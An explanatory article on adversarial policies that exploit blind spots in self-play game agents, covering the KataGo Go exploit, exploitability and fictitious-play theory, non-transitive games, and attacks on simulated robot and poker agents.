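# Blind spots of self-play-trained agents revealed by adversarial policies

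## Go, self-play and the meaning of exploitability

In self-play training, a game-playing program learns from games against its current self or its past versions. Self-play needs no human games to copy, and it has produced programs far stronger than any person at Go, chess and shogi. An adversarial policy is a strategy, using only legal moves, that is trained or designed to make a particular opponent fail. Researchers have used adversarial policies to show that self-play programs can have blind spots, which are classes of situations that a program misjudges badly and that its training opponents rarely or never produced.

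The best-studied case is KataGo, an open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well beyond human strength. Amateurs easily beat this opponent. The opponent beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

This is awkward because a self-play agent is both trained and largely judged against its co-evolving population, the opponents that develop alongside it. What does a long record of wins against that population show about competence at the game? Can adversarial training, which is further training on attacks already found, fix the blind spots?

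### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Computer Go commonly uses the rules in John Tromp and Bill Taylor's *The game of Go*, which define the game in ten short statements. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, and all the group's stones are removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari.

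A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone played into the first eye has no liberties and is removed immediately. A group with only one eye can be captured, because once its outside liberties are gone, a stone in the eye takes the last one. Players call a group alive if it can avoid capture against good play and dead if it cannot. (Some groups live without two eyes, in a standoff called seki where either side would lose stones by moving first.) A group can be dead many moves before anyone captures it, so judging life and death requires either reading ahead or recognising the shape. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* also defines a stricter category, the pass-alive group, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row.

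Captures can undo one another, so a game could loop endlessly. The Tromp-Taylor rules prevent this with the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then gets a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point that connects only to its own colour. White also gets a fixed bonus, komi, for moving second (6.5 points in Wang and colleagues' matches). People usually stop early, agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Automatic scoring skips this step, so a dead stone that hasn't been captured still counts for its owner, and the opponent gets no points for the empty area around it because that area connects to both colours. KataGo's training rules make an exception only for stones inside provably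 safe territory. A program that passes too soon can therefore lose a game that two people would have scored as a win for it.

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, says the handicap gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He won it by 11.5 points, with five hours on his clock against KataGo's 20 seconds a move. The match gives some idea of how much stronger KataGo is than the best human in ordinary play.

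### How KataGo plays and learns

KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its core is a neural network that takes in the position, the recent moves and the rules in force, and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, which is higher for moves that are likely to be good. The value head estimates the chance that the player to move will win.

Both outputs are quick guesses, and Monte Carlo tree search combines them into a choice of move. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current board and walks down the tree, and at every step it takes the move c with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the score as

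score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of earlier passes through c, and N is the total number of passes through all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(c) grows. When the search reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the path. After the search, KataGo picks its move according to how often the search passed through each candidate, strongly favouring the most explored. The number of positions KataGo examines before a move is called its number of visits.

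Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, since a bad move often looks bad three moves later. But V(c) is mostly an average of the value head's outputs. If the value head is wrong about a whole class of positions, more visits may just average the same error until the search goes deep enough to reach positions outside that class.

The number of visits strongly affects ordinary playing strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest KataGo network they could reliably rate in 2022 plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for the later network they attacked. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

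Training begins from random play. KataGo plays both sides of a game, and positions where it ran a full search become training examples. The policy head learns to reproduce how the search divided its visits among the moves, and the value head learns to predict who went on to win. Leaving out some extra terms that speed up learning, training minimises

loss = −1.5 × Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + a small penalty on large weights

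Here z is the actual result, ẑ is the predicted result, π is the search's distribution over moves, and π̂ is the policy head's distribution. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating the search, and the improved network then guides a better search.

Wu's main run took 19 days on up to 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. Training the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked took about 57 million games and at least 15,881 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100). Volunteers have continued the training since, and KataGo's training site announced another very strong network in April 2026.

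During training, Wu tested each new network against the current one, and the new network took over self-play once it won at least 100 of 200 games. Wu also tested KataGo against two outside programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, but both were replications of AlphaZero and had learned in much the same way as KataGo.

KataGo's self-play training included unusual positions as well as polished games. Wu varied the rules, the board size and the komi. About 5% of games were handicap games, and another 5% branched early into highly unusual openings. In 2.5% of positions, the game branched to try an alternative move. The aim was partly to give KataGo experience of positions "where both sides have played highly suboptimally". A lack of strange positions is therefore a weak explanation for what went wrong later. A more plausible explanation is that the same network resumed play on both sides after each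 random disturbance. If the value head wrongly rates a group as safe, the side that could attack the group is unlikely to do so, because it relies on the same wrong rating.

### Best responses and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Go is zero-sum if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. A policy assigns a probability to each legal move in every position. KataGo with a given network is a different policy at 512 visits than at 4,096.

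We write u(σ, π) for the average payoff to policy σ against policy π. Moving first makes a difference in Go, so for convenience we treat each match as two games, with each side playing Black once, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* does (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020).

The best response to π is whichever σ makes u(σ, π) largest. It has to do well against π and nothing else. The minimax value of the game, v*, is the most that a player can guarantee against an opponent who always replies with a best response:

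v* = max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ]

With the colours swapped in this way neither side has an advantage, and v* is zero. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games the equilibrium policies are exactly those that guarantee the minimax value. The exploitability of a policy π is then

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v*

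or, in words, the payoff of the best response against the policy, minus the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0. The random player also only breaks even against the one who always chooses rock, so being unexploitable is different from being good at punishing weak play.

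Calculating the maximum exactly means working through the whole game tree. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Exploitability* that this is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points. Go has about 10^170. Researchers therefore train an adversary and measure how well it does. The adversary is one of the policies the formula maximizes over, so its payoff cannot exceed the maximum, and its payoff minus v* is a lower bound on exploitability. The adversary of Wang and colleagues won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so its payoff was 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

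A failed attack, on the other hand, is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a very weak player of simplified hold'em that calls every bet. The exact best response wins 2.33 big blinds a game from this player (a big blind is the standard forced bet), but the trained adversary won only 1.61. In chess, their method beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style agent but not later ones. They suspect that the adversary never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, in which case its failure doesn't show that those versions were safe.

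Exploitability also doesn't track overall playing strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one losing line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because the best response beats either of them every time. KataGo almost certainly has a losing line somewhere, since perfect play at Go is out of reach. The existence of an exploit is therefore less informative than how much effort it takes to find one and whether a weak human player would have avoided the same mistake.

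### What the attacker may do

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) developed an attack setup for simulated robots, which Wang and colleagues adapted to Go. The attacker controls one player, the adversary. The other player, the victim, has a fixed policy and does not learn between games. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing the victim also makes the attacker's task much easier, because the attacker can treat the victim's moves as part of the environment. This reduces the two-player game to a single-player learning problem that standard methods can handle.

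The adversary can only place stones or pass, and cannot tamper with the board or the victim's input. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack by Lan and colleagues, which added two moves of the attacker's choosing to a position. They object that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves could simply make the opponent resign.

Gleave and colleagues let the attacker see only the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues allow gray-box access, where the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone with a working copy of a program has at least this much access.

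The contest was still arguably lopsided, because the adversary that beat KataGo trained on about a million games against an opponent that could not adapt. Wang and colleagues address this partly by reporting the adversary's training compute, about 14% of KataGo's, and by limiting the adversary to 600 visits a move. This rules out the trivial attack of training for longer than the victim or searching more deeply. They also expected self-play to have removed the easy exploits already, so KataGo looked like a hard target.

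### Telling an exploit from better play

Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call it an attack if someone found a more efficient training method that produced a program stronger than KataGo with a fraction of the compute. They look instead for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary.

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. When an adversary beats a victim but loses to players the victim beats, general skill cannot account for the adversary's wins, and a specific weakness in the victim is the natural explanation.

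KataGo's adversary easily meets the test. A Go novice who co-wrote the paper beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. It then played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server, where its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The comparison's one flaw is that the adversary chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the adversary's tactics transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo.

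The loop also complicates the ratings used to call an agent "superhuman". Systems such as Elo give each player a single number, which makes sense only if results are mostly transitive. Wang and colleagues relied on that assumption when they estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of comparisons leading back to ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four leading professionals. Their adversary has no sensible place on such a scale, because it would have to rank above KataGo but below the novice who beat it.

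## What game theory says self-play does and does not guarantee

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and so to unexploitable play. Wang and colleagues mention this as a reason one might have expected KataGo to be robust. The proofs are correct, but KataGo still lost, so the explanation has to lie in what the proofs assume.

### Fictitious play

The oldest idealised version of self-play is fictitious play, introduced by Brown (1949) in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a RAND Corporation report. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Each counts how often the other has used each strategy and, in every round, plays a best response to those frequencies. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's players update in turn, while in modern textbooks they update at the same time.

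Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that both variants work for every finite two-player zero-sum game. After t rounds, let L(t) be the least that the first player's accumulated mixture can earn against any reply, and let H(t) be the most that anyone can earn against the second player's mixture. Then

L(t) ≤ v* ≤ H(t), and both L(t) and H(t) approach v* as t grows

The gap H(t) − L(t) is the sum of the two mixtures' exploitabilities, so the theorem means that both exploitabilities go to zero.

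Rock-paper-scissors shows why the averaging matters. A program that starts with rock and trains only against its latest version cycles forever through paper, scissors and rock. Each version always beats the one before it, yet each has an exploitability of 1. Fictitious play from the same start goes rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, if ties go to the new move. The best response to the average of those nine rounds wins only 1/9 of a point per game, and after t rounds it wins 1/t. The strategy in any single round still has an exploitability of 1. To benefit from the theorem, a player has to draw one of the past strategies at random for each game.

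The zero-sum condition matters because fictitious play can fail to converge without it, as in a three-by-three game by Lloyd Shapley that Berger recalls. Robinson's proof also gives no useful limit on the number of rounds needed. It works by induction on the size of the payoff table, and each extra row or column multiplies the bound on rounds by at least 8a/ε, where a is the largest payoff and ε is the acceptable gap. With payoffs of ±1 and a gap of 0.1, each additional strategy multiplies the bound by at least 80. Czarnecki and colleagues count more than 10^567 behaviourally different strategies in tic-tac-toe. Convergence can be much faster than the bound, as it is in rock-paper-scissors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

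Listing complete strategies is hopeless for a game with many moves. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, gave a version that works position by position, so that the cost of a round grows in proportion to the number of positions. It builds on a looser form of fictitious play in which a player's average strategy Π changes according to

Π(t+1) = (1 − α) × Π(t) + α × [B(t+1) + M(t+1)]

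Here B is an approximate best response to the opponent's average strategy, at most ε worse than the true one. M is the error in learning the average, and α is the step size. Convergence still holds if the best responses become exact in the limit (ε shrinks to zero), the steps α shrink to zero but add up to infinity, and the errors M cancel out in the long run.

The full version of the method visits every position in every round. Heinrich and colleagues also built a sampled version, fictitious self-play, which learns from the positions that come up in games. It starts from strategies that give every legal move some probability, so every part of the game can be reached. Sampling can be much faster because it concentrates on likely situations. In one test on the last betting round of a poker game, with about 10 million states, the sampled version reduced exploitability to 0.11 in 30 seconds,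 while the full version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether the sampled version is guaranteed to converge when each round gets only a limited amount of computation.

Newer theorems cover methods closer to current practice. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites proofs that policy-gradient learning, a standard way of training networks by trial and error, reaches an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the training objective includes a suitable regularising term. The time needed is polynomial in the number of states, and a game the size of Go has too many states for this to be a practical guarantee.

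### What KataGo leaves out

KataGo plays a finite two-player zero-sum game, as the theorems require, but its training drops most of their other assumptions.

AlphaZero-style self-play trains an agent to imitate its own search and never computes a best response to an opponent. This usually makes the agent stronger, but doesn't guarantee that its remaining error will shrink to zero.

KataGo also does not average over past versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes fictitious self-play, in which agents sample their games so that their training data resemble play against their opponents' average strategy. KataGo plays only against its current network. Old games may stay in the training data for a while, but they supply only positions and results, and the old versions don't return as opponents. The program people download is a single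 late network, which corresponds to the latest strategy in fictitious play, not the average.

KataGo's training also covers only a tiny fraction of possible Go positions. At roughly 200 moves a game, the 57 million games behind the network that Wang and colleagues attacked contain about 10 billion positions. KataGo has to generalise from these to all other positions, whereas the position-by-position version of fictitious play keeps a separate entry for each decision. Because the network uses the same weights for every position, correcting its judgement of one kind of position can also change its judgement of another.

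### A winning record with a hole in it

A strategy can beat every known opponent and still have the worst possible weakness against an unknown one. Suppose a game has three known strategies, A, B and C, where A beats B and C, and B beats C. A program that keeps switching to the best response ends up at A and stays there, because no known strategy beats it. A's exploitability is 0 when measured against only these three strategies.

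Now add a strategy X, which beats A but loses to B and C. The table gives each row's payoff against each column.

| | A | B | C | X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| X | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A hasn't changed, but its exploitability is now 1, the maximum. X wins one match out of three and ties with C for last place, so anyone who selected strategies by their average result would discard X.

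That would be a mistake, because the only unexploitable way to play this game is to choose A, B or X with probability 1/3 each. C is never played, even though it has the same total as X. B, which A seemed to make redundant, is now needed to counter X. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that an agent that looks dominated may always belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Results from a finite population cannot rule this out without further assumptions about the game.

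In Go, KataGo corresponds to A, human amateurs to B, and KataGo's adversary to X. X would have passed Wu's test for promoting new KataGo networks, which only required beating the current network. But self-play has to produce X before the test can promote it. If a program did switch to X, the best response to X could be B, and the best response to B could be A, so the program could end up back where it started.

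### Why Go is not rock-paper-scissors

A safe player has to randomise in rock-paper-scissors but not in Go, where the players take turns and see every move. Fan and Farina illustrate the contrast with matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and the first wins if the coins match. If the second player sees the first coin, the fixed rule "show the other side" wins every time. If the second player can't see it, the only safe plan is to choose at random.

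Because the superko rule forces every game of Go to end, one could in principle work backwards from the final positions. (A "position" here includes the earlier board arrangements that superko forbids repeating.) A komi of 6.5 rules out draws, so every final position is a win for Black or for White. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a win for that player, and otherwise it is a loss. Repeating this back to the empty board gives a best move in every position. A player who follows these moves always wins when playing the colour that can force a win from the empty board, and so never does worse than split a two-game match in which the players swap colours.

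Such a perfect player would tie with or beat A, B, C and X. A cycle like the one in the table is therefore among strategies that people and programs have found so far, and can't include perfect play. It also doesn't show that good Go requires randomising.

Perfect information also means that self-play could in principle work without averaging. Suppose that in every legal position, a program chooses the best move on the assumption that both sides will then play as it does. Its moves are correct one step from the end, which makes them correct two steps from the end, and so on back to the first move. KataGo would be unexploitable if it met this condition, but the condition covers every legal position, including those that only a very bad player would bring about. A program can meet it in all the positions that arise in its own games and still fail badly in others.

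### Splitting a game into ranking and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that one can split any game of this kind into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Write φ(v, w) for the payoff to agent v against agent w, and let f(v) be v's average payoff against some chosen distribution of opponents. Then

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The bracket is the transitive part, which works like a difference in ratings. "Transitive" is stricter here than usual, because the margins have to add up as well as the order. The remainder c is the cyclic part. It averages to zero for every agent, so an agent that does better than expected against one opponent must do worse than expected against another. In rock-paper-scissors with equal weights, f is zero for every strategy and the whole game is cyclic.

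Applying the formula to the table with equal weights gives A and B a rating of +1/4 and C and X a rating of −1/4. From the ratings alone, A should beat X by 1/2, but it loses by 1. The cyclic part of that match is therefore −3/2, which is three times the size of the transitive part and opposite in sign.

A strategy's rating depends on which opponents it is tested against. Suppose strategy A averages 0.667 against an equal mix of A, B and C, but loses every game to X. If X makes up one opponent in a thousand and the others share the rest equally, A's rating falls only to 0.666. A rating from ordinary opponents can therefore look almost the same whether or not there is a strategy that always beats A.

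Balduzzi and colleagues write that self-play "assumes transitivity", meaning that an agent that improves on the latest version also improves on all the earlier ones. They compared self-play with three methods that train against a whole population, in two games about dividing resources between contested areas. The final agent from self-play did worst in both games. When they kept all of self-play's past agents instead of just the last, it still did worst in one game but did slightly better than two of the population methods in the other. This is some evidence that discarding past versions hurts performance, although both games are far more cyclic than Go is likely to be.

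### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy, such as Go, have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of about that skill. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards the strongest strategies, where there are few good ways left to play, and towards the weakest, which are trying to lose.

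Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle is very wide. In their construction for Go, each player fills the 180 points in its half of the board, and the order of its moves encodes an identification number. The players then look up both numbers in a shared table that lists who should win, and play accordingly. The 180! possible orders are enough to encode about 1,000 bits. Since the table can contain any pattern, it can contain a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would play like this, and we can learn little about strong players from the construction.

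Their evidence that the top narrows is empirical, not a proof. It comes from samples of about 1,000 agents per game, mostly standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, plus some that try to lose. The Go boards were three by three and four by four. To measure the width at each level, they found an equilibrium mixture of the sampled agents, put every agent in that mixture into one group, removed the group and repeated. Large groups mean a lot of cycling. The groups were largest at middling skill in all the real games, though even on the three-by-three Go board the strongest group contained more than one agent.

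*JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), applies the same kind of grouping to over 10,000 human games from an online platform. It also finds the most cycling among players of medium strength.

Wang and colleagues see a tension between the spinning-top hypothesis and their own result. If Go becomes more transitive as skill rises, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Whether this contradicts the hypothesis depends on how strictly one reads it.

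In the simplest version, strategies lie in layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so any cycle must fit inside a single layer. KataGo, the adversary and the novice who beat the adversary would all have to be in the same layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that KataGo is near the narrow tip. The looser version, based on the groups described above, only requires each group as a whole to do at least as well as any lower group, so individual members can lose to weaker players. For the four strategies in the table, the procedure puts A, B and X in the top group and C alone below them, even though X and C have the same total. A player can therefore be in the top group and still lose to most opponents, as long as it beats the right one.

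The adversary is consistent with everything Czarnecki and colleagues proved, but it undermines the inference, tempting from their picture, that a program which beats everyone it meets must be in the part of the game where cycles hardly matter. Their samples were also poorly suited to finding an adversary like this. Almost none of the agents had trained to beat a particular strong opponent, and the people in the Xiangqi records hadn't played a million games against a single frozen opponent. The exception was 900 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, where Czarnecki and colleagues report that cycles began to emerge as "exploiter" agents joined the population.

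Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm trained to beat a given set of agents may find a very weak strategy that still beats them. They cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. They also suggest that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people.

They also show when training with a population is guaranteed to reach the top of a layered game. Training must keep a fixed number of past strategies and always replace one of them with a strategy that beats them all, and the population must be at least as large as the widest layer it still has to get through. Ordinary self-play has a population of one, so the guarantee covers it only where there are no cycles. In Go, the guarantee would require at least 2^1000 agents for a layer containing the giant cycle. In simulations with the sampled agents,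 small populations went round in circles, while sufficiently large ones nearly always reached the best strategy. The size needed varied by game. Results like these motivate methods that deliberately grow a population, such as policy-space response oracles and leagues.

### Positions that almost never come up

A strong program can have a blind spot even without cycles, because errors in rare positions barely affect its average training error. Suppose a network rates one class of certainly lost positions as certain wins, and these make up one in ten million positions in its training games. Even though each error has the maximum size of 1, together they add only 0.0000001 to the average error. If the average is otherwise 0.1, that is an increase of one part in a million. KataGo's loss function gives confident mistakes more weight, but not nearly enough to offset their rarity. A wrong prediction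 made with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 1.5 × ln(1000), or about 10.4, which at this frequency adds only about 0.000001 to the average loss.

Test matches wouldn't reveal the problem either. Ten million positions come from about 50,000 games, so a 200-game test between two networks has roughly a 0.4% chance of including one such position. Even if one came up, two networks that share the error may not exploit it.

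An opponent who can steer the game into such a position every time faces a completely different program. Let d(s) be how often position s occurs in training, let q(s) be how often it occurs against this opponent, and let e(s) be the size of the network's error there. Then

Σ q(s) × e(s) ≤ K × Σ d(s) × e(s)

where K is the largest value of q(s)/d(s). The sum on the right is the average error in training, and the sum on the left is the average error against the opponent. If K is ten million, the training error has to be below one billionth to guarantee an average error of 0.01 against this opponent. No realistic amount of training gets there. The opponent's steering may not take much skill, because a program that misjudges a position has no reason to avoid it.

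However, rarity alone doesn't cause a blind spot. Almost every position in the middle of a Go game is new, and KataGo handles most of them superbly because what it has learned carries over from similar positions. A blind spot occurs only when the network also treats a rare position like a familiar one whose correct answer is different. The bound allows this, but we can't use it to work out how often it happens.

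### Relative and absolute progress

Researchers who evolved competing programs in simulation met a related measurement problem well before KataGo. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other. A score against current opponents is ambiguous because the opponents are changing too, so improvement can look like stagnation if both sides improve at the same rate. Cliff and Miller proposed additional measures, including matches between current individuals and the ancestors of their opponents.

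Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack made the distinction between relative and absolute progress especially clear in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). Their players were numbers or short lists of numbers, so the researchers could see each player's actual ability directly and compare it with the player's results against the others. The results did not always match the ability, particularly when the rules for winning allowed cycles.

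The cycle from A to X to B and back to A is an extreme case. Each new champion beats the old one in every game, so a chart of wins over the previous version would show perfect progress forever. Matches against earlier champions would expose the cycle by showing what the program had forgotten. For example, X would lose to B if B was among them. But these matches can't reveal a weakness that no earlier champion exploited, so they wouldn't help a program that had settled on A without ever meeting X. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore treat generating useful new opponents as a separate and understudied problem.

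### Three possible causes

The theory leaves at least three explanations for a blind spot in a program like KataGo, and each makes different predictions.

One possible explanation for the weakness is that self-play cycled among strategies. KataGo might have learned to handle a certain attack, then lost the skill once its opponents stopped using that attack. If so, the weakness should come and go across the saved versions of the network, and training against old versions should greatly reduce it.

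If the problem is instead missing coverage, meaning that self-play produced few or none of the relevant positions, every version of the agent should be weak in them, and training against old versions shouldn't help. Adding enough of these positions to the training data should help, and the improvement should extend to variations on the attack that weren't in the new data.

The remaining possibility is that the network can't represent the feature that matters, or can do so only with great difficulty. One such feature could be whether a long chain of stones closes into a ring. Extra training would then correct the network's play only on the shapes it included, and an attacker who looked for new shapes would keep finding them.

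These causes can combine, since a network poorly suited to representing a feature will need more examples to learn it. If a retrained program stops the old attack but loses to a slightly different one, it could have had too few examples or the wrong architecture. Separating the two would require training a different architecture on the same games and checking whether the weakness remains.

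## Trained attacks on agents in robotics, poker and football simulations

Before anyone attacked KataGo, researchers had found severe weaknesses in agents for several other games. Those agents were much less impressive than KataGo, and some of the poker programs weren't trained by self-play in the usual sense. But the experiments took little enough compute that researchers could run some useful tests, such as blinding the victim.

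### Simulated robots

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to compete against each other in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), and Gleave and colleagues used agents from that work as their victims. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo, two humanoids, or two four-legged "ants", try to knock each other over. Each agent receives numbers that describe its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

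Bansal and colleagues first trained each agent against the latest version of its opponent, but one side tended to get ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen old versions worked much better, and they describe the resulting policies as more robust. This method is closer to fictitious play than KataGo's training is, although each released agent is a single policy rather than an average of policies. These victims should have been fairly safe if forgetting old opponents were the only problem.

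Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, between 1.5% and 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million used to train the victims. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary got a reward only at the end of a bout, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The table gives the win rates Gleave and colleagues report against the median victim in each contest, next to those of the best ordinary opponent from Bansal and colleagues' collection.

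| Contest | Ordinary opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 71% | 63% |

In the first two contests, the adversary never stands up and instead falls to the ground in a contorted position. The runner fails to reach the line even though nobody is blocking its way. In Sumo, an agent that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary kneels in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims lost 87% of its bouts against this adversary, mostly by falling over as it tried to tackle. The other two lost 63% and 44%, and an ordinary opponent did better against them. The scoring also helped the adversary a little, because Gleave and colleagues gave it a win when the victim fell untouched, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted this as a draw.

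A fallen opponent might have been unfamiliar because of the original rewards. Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker its full reward only if it was still standing at the end, and gave the goalkeeper a bonus for standing. By late in training, runners and kickers had probably met few opponents that lay down deliberately.

Unfamiliar behavior alone isn't enough to make a victim fail. Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or not at all, and these won less than 1% of the time in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend, which suggests the kickers often failed without any adversary. The adversary had found particular postures that made the victim fail. Random movement almost never won in the first two games, even though it produced activations in the victim's network almost as unusual as the adversary's.

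### The victim that could not see

Gleave and colleagues then tested the same adversary against a "masked" victim, replacing the opponent's position in the victim's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a bout. The masked runner moved as if the blocker had never left its starting place.

Masking the runner's view of its opponent raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. But against the adversary, the masked runner won 99% of the time, while the runner that could see won only 14%.

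This is the most informative result in the paper because it shows that the adversary wasn't physically blocking the runner and that the runner was able to reach the line. The runner failed because of how its network responded to the sight of the adversary. A robust runner could have won by ignoring the adversary.

The results also form a loop like the one in Go. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the ordinary blocker, and the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner. The third result is the weakest, since the normal runner wins only 53% to 47%. This contest had only one trained runner, so the most striking numbers all come from a single victim.

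Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they see. A humanoid victim receives 24 numbers describing the adversary's joints, while an ant receives 15, and the adversary never won more than 12% of its bouts against ants. This fits the hypothesis, but the ant's four legs also make it harder to knock over than the two-legged humanoid.

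### What retraining achieved

Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 86% to 11%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner. The new adversary won 88% of the time, so by this measure the runner was no safer than before.

Unlike the first adversary, the second got in the runner's way, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hint that several rounds of retraining might eventually protect against a range of attacks. But the new adversary also won 76% of its bouts against the original runner, which therefore had at least one weakness that the first attack had not found.

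Retraining can also damage ordinary play. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021; not the Wu who created KataGo) reports that victims retrained on games against an adversary learned to beat it but could no longer beat ordinary opponents. The same researchers built a stronger attack, which rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions, especially when the victim's network is most sensitive to the adversary. It won about 60% of bouts on average in the simulated robot games, compared with 50% for the original method, and 100% of games in a version of Pong, compared with 90%. The earlier win rates therefore underestimated how exploitable such agents were.

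These results are evidence against cycling as a full explanation, because the victims had practised against old opponents. They don't show whether the victims failed because their training didn't cover such opponents or because of a limitation of the network. Testing the retrained runner against a slightly different fallen body would help distinguish the two, but the second adversary used a different approach.

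### Poker programs that do worse than folding

Researchers can measure a poker program's weakness in chips. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested four programs that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. All four were built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and two of them, Slumbot and Act1, came second and third in 2016.

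The designers of these programs made the game smaller by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes. They then solved the smaller game approximately with counterfactual regret minimization, an iterative method whose average strategy approaches an equilibrium. During a match, the program finds the most similar situation in the smaller game and plays the strategy stored for it. These programs therefore have the averaging that KataGo lacks, but only for the smaller game.

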